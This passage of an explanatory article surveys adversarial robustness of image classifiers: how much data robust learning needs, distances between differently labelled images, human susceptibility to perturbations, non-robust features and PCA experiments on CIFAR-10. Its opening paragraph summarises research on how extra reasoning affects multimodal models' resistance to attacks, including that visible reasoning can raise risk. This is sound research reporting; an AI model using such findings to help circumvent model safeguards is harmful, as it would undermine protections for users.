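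Models can also spend more computation when they answer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that this can make models that process both images and text much more robust to strong attacks, but only if training has prepared them to follow their security rules on such inputs. Better performance on ordinary inputs does not necessarily carry over to attacked ones. The paper also discusses 2025 work by Wu and colleagues, who found that longer reasoning can even increase the risk when an attacker can see the reasoning or when the model acts on its own.

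## What the cases share, and which of them real images resemble

Learning a robust classifier in the constructed problems described so far takes anywhere from two to about 10^925 examples. The table compares these problems. In it, d is the input dimension, k the intrinsic dimension and V the VC dimension.

| Problem | Examples needed | Perfectly robust classifier exists | Learner | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
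| Concentric spheres | exponential in d | yes | aims only for accuracy, with an error rate of 1/n | errors must be extremely rare before they are far away |
| Concentric spheres | 2 | yes | uses only the distance from the centre | there is one number to learn |
| Gaussian clusters | grows as √d | almost | any | noise in the weights must average out |
| Flat boundary in a narrow gap | grows as d | yes | any | only one flat boundary fits; in a wider gap the factor d can disappear |
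| Compact clusters | no fixed power of d is enough | yes | gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network | training settles on a fragile network, although nearest neighbours would be robust |
| Parallel sheets | exponential in k | yes | nearest neighbours or idealised adversarial training | examples must cover the sheets; k + 2 are enough if the learner knows they are flat and parallel |
| Hypercube | exponential in d | yes | any | every labelling of the corners is possible |
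| Monotone conjunctions | exponential in the number of bits flipped | yes | any | errors count even where the attacker changes the true class |
| Any family with a robust member | grows as V | assumed | vote among robust classifiers | V can itself be exponential in d |

Most of the differences between the cases depend on how complex the simplest robust classifier is and whether training is designed to find it. For the concentric spheres, the simplest robust classifier is a threshold on a single number, but a learner trained only for accuracy may not find it. For the hypercube, the simplest one is usually a list of 2^(d−1) labels.

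A classifier is complex in this sense if it takes a long description, and one with a very irregular boundary can have a short description. Suppose the learner in the 23-dimensional hypercube problem knows that the class depends on whether the number of −1s among certain large coordinates is even or odd, but not which of the 22 large coordinates count. Changing any coordinate that counts changes the class, so the boundary is very irregular. But there are only 2²² possible rules, and each random example eliminates any given wrong rule with a probability of one half. After 40 examples, the chance that any wrong rule is left is at most 1 in 260,000. A nearest-neighbour classifier with the same examples would be right only about half the time, because it doesn't search for rules of this kind.

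The Gaussian clusters and the monotone conjunctions do not fit this pattern, because their robust classifiers are simple. The table lists other reasons why learning them takes more data.

Nobody knows what the simplest robust classifier for photographs looks like, so the evidence about real images is indirect.

### The distance between differently labelled images

A robust classifier cannot exist if images of different classes are too close together. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the smallest L∞ distances between differently labelled images in four datasets. One of them, Restricted ImageNet, sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes. The last column gives half the smallest distance divided by the usual attack radius. A value above 1 means the regions an attacker can reach around differently labelled images do not overlap.

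| Dataset | Usual ε | Two training images | A test and a training image | Half the smallest distance, divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The closest pair in CIFAR-10 differs by 54 of the 255 brightness steps in at least one colour value. Yang and colleagues left out three images from SVHN and a few from Restricted ImageNet, mostly duplicates with conflicting labels.

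They also prove that separated classes always allow a robust classifier. Suppose that any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier assigns each input to the class whose nearest possible member is closest. Before an attack, the input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class. A perturbation shorter than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the answer stays correct.

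But building this classifier requires knowing every possible member of each class. Measuring distance to the training examples instead gives a nearest-neighbour classifier, and Yang and colleagues note that the two are the same only with unlimited data. The difference can be large on the hypercube, where the classes are very well separated, with corners of different classes 2 apart in L∞, yet learning to classify them robustly takes exponentially many examples.

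Apart from near-duplicates, photographs with different labels would be well separated even if the labels were assigned at random, because two unrelated photographs nearly always differ strongly in at least one pixel.

The distances in the table also describe only the images in these datasets. Yang and colleagues accept that an unlimited supply of images might include closer pairs from different classes, but argue that such pairs are too rare to appear in the test sets. But an attacker can create them. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, perturbations of only 8/255 turned some pictures of one animal into pictures of another.

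Yang and colleagues trained some standard networks with access to the test images, to check that such networks can represent a robust classifier. On CIFAR-10, one of these networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly under attack at ε = 0.031. The same design, trained with the same robust method but without the test images, classified 41.75% correctly under attack. The network is therefore large enough to be robust on these 10,000 images, and the difficulty is generalising to images it has not seen. Being robust on all photographs might still take a larger network.

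Ordinary remedies for overfitting recover only a little of the loss. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised the robust test accuracy of a TRADES network from 48.6% to 52.3%. It narrowed the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images from 42.7 to 26.5 points, but mostly by lowering accuracy on the training images. With two other robust training methods, dropout slightly reduced robust test accuracy.

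### Human vision as an existence proof

Prach and Lampert use human vision as evidence that a robust classifier exists. People supply the labels for image datasets, so they are accurate almost by definition, and a small perturbation doesn't normally change what they see.

Small perturbations do influence people, however. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that images designed to fool networks also caused more errors in people who saw them only briefly. When participants had to choose between two wrong classes, the perturbation affected their choice.

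In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that adversarial perturbations influence people even without a time limit. In each of three experiments, they showed nearly 400 people pairs of almost identical pictures. One experiment paired two versions of the same photograph, perturbed towards different wrong classes, such as sheep and chair. Participants chose which version looked more like a sheep, or which looked more like a chair. The limit on the change to each colour value ranged from 2 to 16 brightness steps. On average, people's choices favoured the version that networks preferred by about 3 to 7 percentage points, and the bias grew with the size of the perturbation.

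These choices show that people are sensitive to the perturbations, but not that they misclassify the pictures, because neither answer contradicted what the photograph showed. In a separate test, people had unlimited time to decide whether a picture showed a cat or a dog. They made errors on 13.5% of the pictures with perturbations of up to 32 steps, and on 8.9% when the same perturbations were upside down. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbations may have caused some of the extra errors by hiding important details. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassifies every picture when perturbations are limited to 8 steps, a quarter of the limit used in this test.

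Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found much stronger effects with larger perturbations in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). Perturbations computed from adversarially trained networks often changed which category people saw, but those computed from ordinary networks did not. According to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 LessWrong essay, the perturbations had an L2 length of up to 30, while two typical ImageNet pictures are about 130 apart, and random perturbations of length 30 did not affect people's answers. For pictures of this size, though, the usual L∞ radius of 4/255 allows an L2 length of only about 6, so the experiments do not show that people fail at the radii used in standard tests.

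Nobody can compute the worst perturbation for a person, because that would require the gradient of the person's visual system. Experimenters have to use neural networks as a substitute, and a better substitute might find smaller perturbations, so Gaziv and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds on human vulnerability.

Other studies have tested whether people and networks interpret the same strange images alike. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can reliably anticipate a network's label, even for images that resemble television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this, reporting that agreement fell to near chance once the experiments controlled for the choice of images and the answer options. Neither result is strong evidence about input margins, since many of these images are not small changes to photographs.

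Human vision supports the claim that a robust classifier exists at small radii, but it doesn't show how much data learning one takes. A commenter on the LessWrong essay estimates that ten years of sight, at 60 frames a second and 12 hours a day, amount to nearly 9.5 billion frames. This number isn't directly comparable to the size of a training set, because successive frames are almost identical and evolution had shaped the visual system before the first frame, but people clearly don't learn to see from only 50,000 small pictures.

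### Faint directions that help ordinary networks

Prach and Lampert tested whether CIFAR-10, like their hypercube, has faint directions that help ordinary learning and large ones that are hard to learn from. They used principal components, which are perpendicular directions in the input space, ordered by how much the images vary along them. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 of them, as many as there are colour values in each image.

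They kept only some of the components and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on the resulting images. The table gives the ordinary network's accuracy on unattacked test images and the 1-Lipschitz network's certified robust accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary accuracy, test | Certified accuracy, training | Certified accuracy, test |
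|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| all | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

The components after the first 512 hold only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network given only these components labels 85% of test images correctly. The 1-Lipschitz network does no better than guessing on the same data, even on its training images. Even with only the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance, an ordinary network reaches 39% accuracy.

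Large variance does not guarantee that a direction is useful. With only the first 16 components, an ordinary network fits at least 99% of the training images but labels just 43% of the test images correctly. Without the usual random crops and flips, a 1-Lipschitz network can reach a certified accuracy of 97% on the training images. Like the large coordinates of the hypercube, these directions let a network memorise the training data robustly but generalise poorly.

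The fourth row combines these 16 large components with the faint ones and leaves out those in between. Adding the faint components doubles ordinary accuracy, from 43% to 86%, but raises certified accuracy only from 31% to 35%. Prach and Lampert take this as a sign that CIFAR-10 shares some characteristics with their hypercube.

However, an attacker cannot erase the faint components as on the hypercube. CIFAR-10's colour values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so an image is typically at an L2 distance of about 14 from the average image. The part of this difference in components 513–3,072 has a length of about 2, or 14 times the attack radius of 0.14. The 1-Lipschitz network's failure suggests that the patterns that distinguish the classes are much fainter than this, or that such networks have trouble finding them. For the last 1,024 components, robust classification does seem impossible,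 because two typical images differ by only about 0.28 there and the attacker can move either one to the midpoint.

### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, had already argued that networks are vulnerable because they use real but fragile patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the class on average, and robust if the correlation remains after the worst allowed perturbation of every input. Useful features that are not robust are called non-robust features. Ordinary training uses them because they improve accuracy, and an attacker can then perturb an input so that they indicate the wrong class.

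To test whether such features generalise, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They chose a random new class for each CIFAR-10 training image.
2. They added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network output the new class.
3. They gave the image the new class as its label. A picture of a dog might now have the label "cat", although it still looked like a dog.

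A new network trained only on these images labelled 63.3% of the original test images correctly. Normal training gives 95.3%, and guessing gives 10%. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in unaltered images and indicate their class.

In a stricter version, the old class determined the new one, so every dog might be relabelled "cat". A network that learned to recognise the visible dogs would then label the real dogs in the test set "cat" and score badly. The trained network still reached 43.7% accuracy.

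Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that contained, as far as possible, only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on this set produced a network that was somewhat robust on the original test images. Building the set required no new photographs, but it did require a network that was already robust.

Prach and Lampert consider this definition of a feature too general to be informative. Even the output of a fragile network qualifies as a non-robust feature, since it correlates with the class until someone attacks the network. Their principal components are more specific because they are fixed directions in the input space. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions whether non-robust features are useful, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, networks should be able to learn good representations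 from them alone.

Some adversarial examples also do not depend on useful features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that cannot be used to train a new network to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network's weights.

Non-robust features help explain why ordinary training doesn't find a robust classifier, but they don't necessarily make one hard to learn. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple problem in which ordinary training uses a non-robust feature, but robust training finds a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier.

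### How far the resemblance to the hypercube goes

Like the hypercube, CIFAR-10 has useful faint directions. But there is good evidence that it lacks the arbitrary labelling that makes the hypercube require so much data to learn.

With only the first 512 components, ordinary accuracy is 91% and certified accuracy is 61%, almost the same as with all the components. So most of what a robust network can learn from 50,000 images is in these larger components. On a hypercube with 3,072 dimensions, no learner given 50,000 examples would do better than chance under attack. Prach and Lampert's combined dataset is more like the hypercube than CIFAR-10 itself is, because it leaves out components 17–512, which seem to matter most for robust generalisation.

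Each doubling of the training set noticeably improves robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on a large hypercube, doubling would make no measurable difference until the examples covered a substantial share of the corners. Generated images also help on CIFAR-10, even when the generator was trained only on the original training images. But a generator trained on some of the hypercube's corners could not supply the correct classes of the others.

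The evidence therefore places CIFAR-10 between the extremes in the table. It doesn't show whether the number of examples needed grows as a power of some dimension, as for the Gaussian clusters, or exponentially in a small intrinsic dimension, as for a learner that must cover the parallel sheets.

### Attackers without a radius

All these experiments limit the attacker to small perturbations, which also gives the defender more labelled data. If every picture within ε of a horse photograph counts as a horse, adversarial training can produce any number of labelled examples from that one photograph. Real attackers do not have to stay within ε, and Yang and colleagues point out that perturbations of limited norm are only a small portion of possible attacks.

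When an attacker can change an input freely, its original class may no longer be correct, because the attacker may have replaced a horse with a truck. The error-region definition therefore requires the classifier to match the true class of any input the attacker produces. The exponential lower bounds for monotone conjunctions use this definition, so they are more relevant to unrestricted changes than to small perturbations, although their rules and data are still artificial.

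*Ironing Out the Squiggles* discusses whether training can ever produce robustness in this wider sense. It quotes a 2018 disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Yudkowsky predicted that classifiers trained by gradient descent would keep "weird squiggles", meaning inputs that look typical but get the wrong label. He did not think any feasible increase in computing power would remove them. Christiano thought it most likely that classifying all perturbations correctly takes a larger network and hence more data, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

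The essay leans towards Christiano's view, mainly because of the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues. If the perturbations that change a robust network's answer also change a person's, the network's decision boundaries are probably close to the person's. A commenter adds that very large image networks rely more on shape and less on texture, as people do. One such network classified images by shape in 87% of test cases, compared with 96% for people. Another commenter replies that these networks still have adversarial examples, which only look less strange.

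The main objection in the comments concerns labels. Adversarial training needs a description of what the attacker may do and the right answer for every input the attacker might produce. Without a radius within which the label is assumed to stay the same, people would have to judge arbitrary inputs, which is slow and expensive if the learner needs many examples. People also have adversarial examples of their own, so their judgements could be wrong. Reliable human judgements would then be scarce, and an image generator cannot replace them.

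Another commenter doubts that a robust classifier exists for many practical categories. Whether a business plan will be profitable, for example, may depend on tiny details, so the boundary between good and bad plans could be extremely irregular. Someone replies that a boundary can be learnable without being smooth, and blames current learning methods. The even-or-odd rule supports this reply in principle, because it is very irregular but can be learned from only 40 examples. That is enough only because the kind of rule is known in advance, and nobody knows what kind of rule separates good business plans from bad ones.

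In some tasks, a program can produce correct labels automatically, even without a radius. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can generate any number of correctly labelled games by playing against itself. But one of the commenters notes that KataGo, a Go program trained mainly this way, is vulnerable to adversarial attacks.
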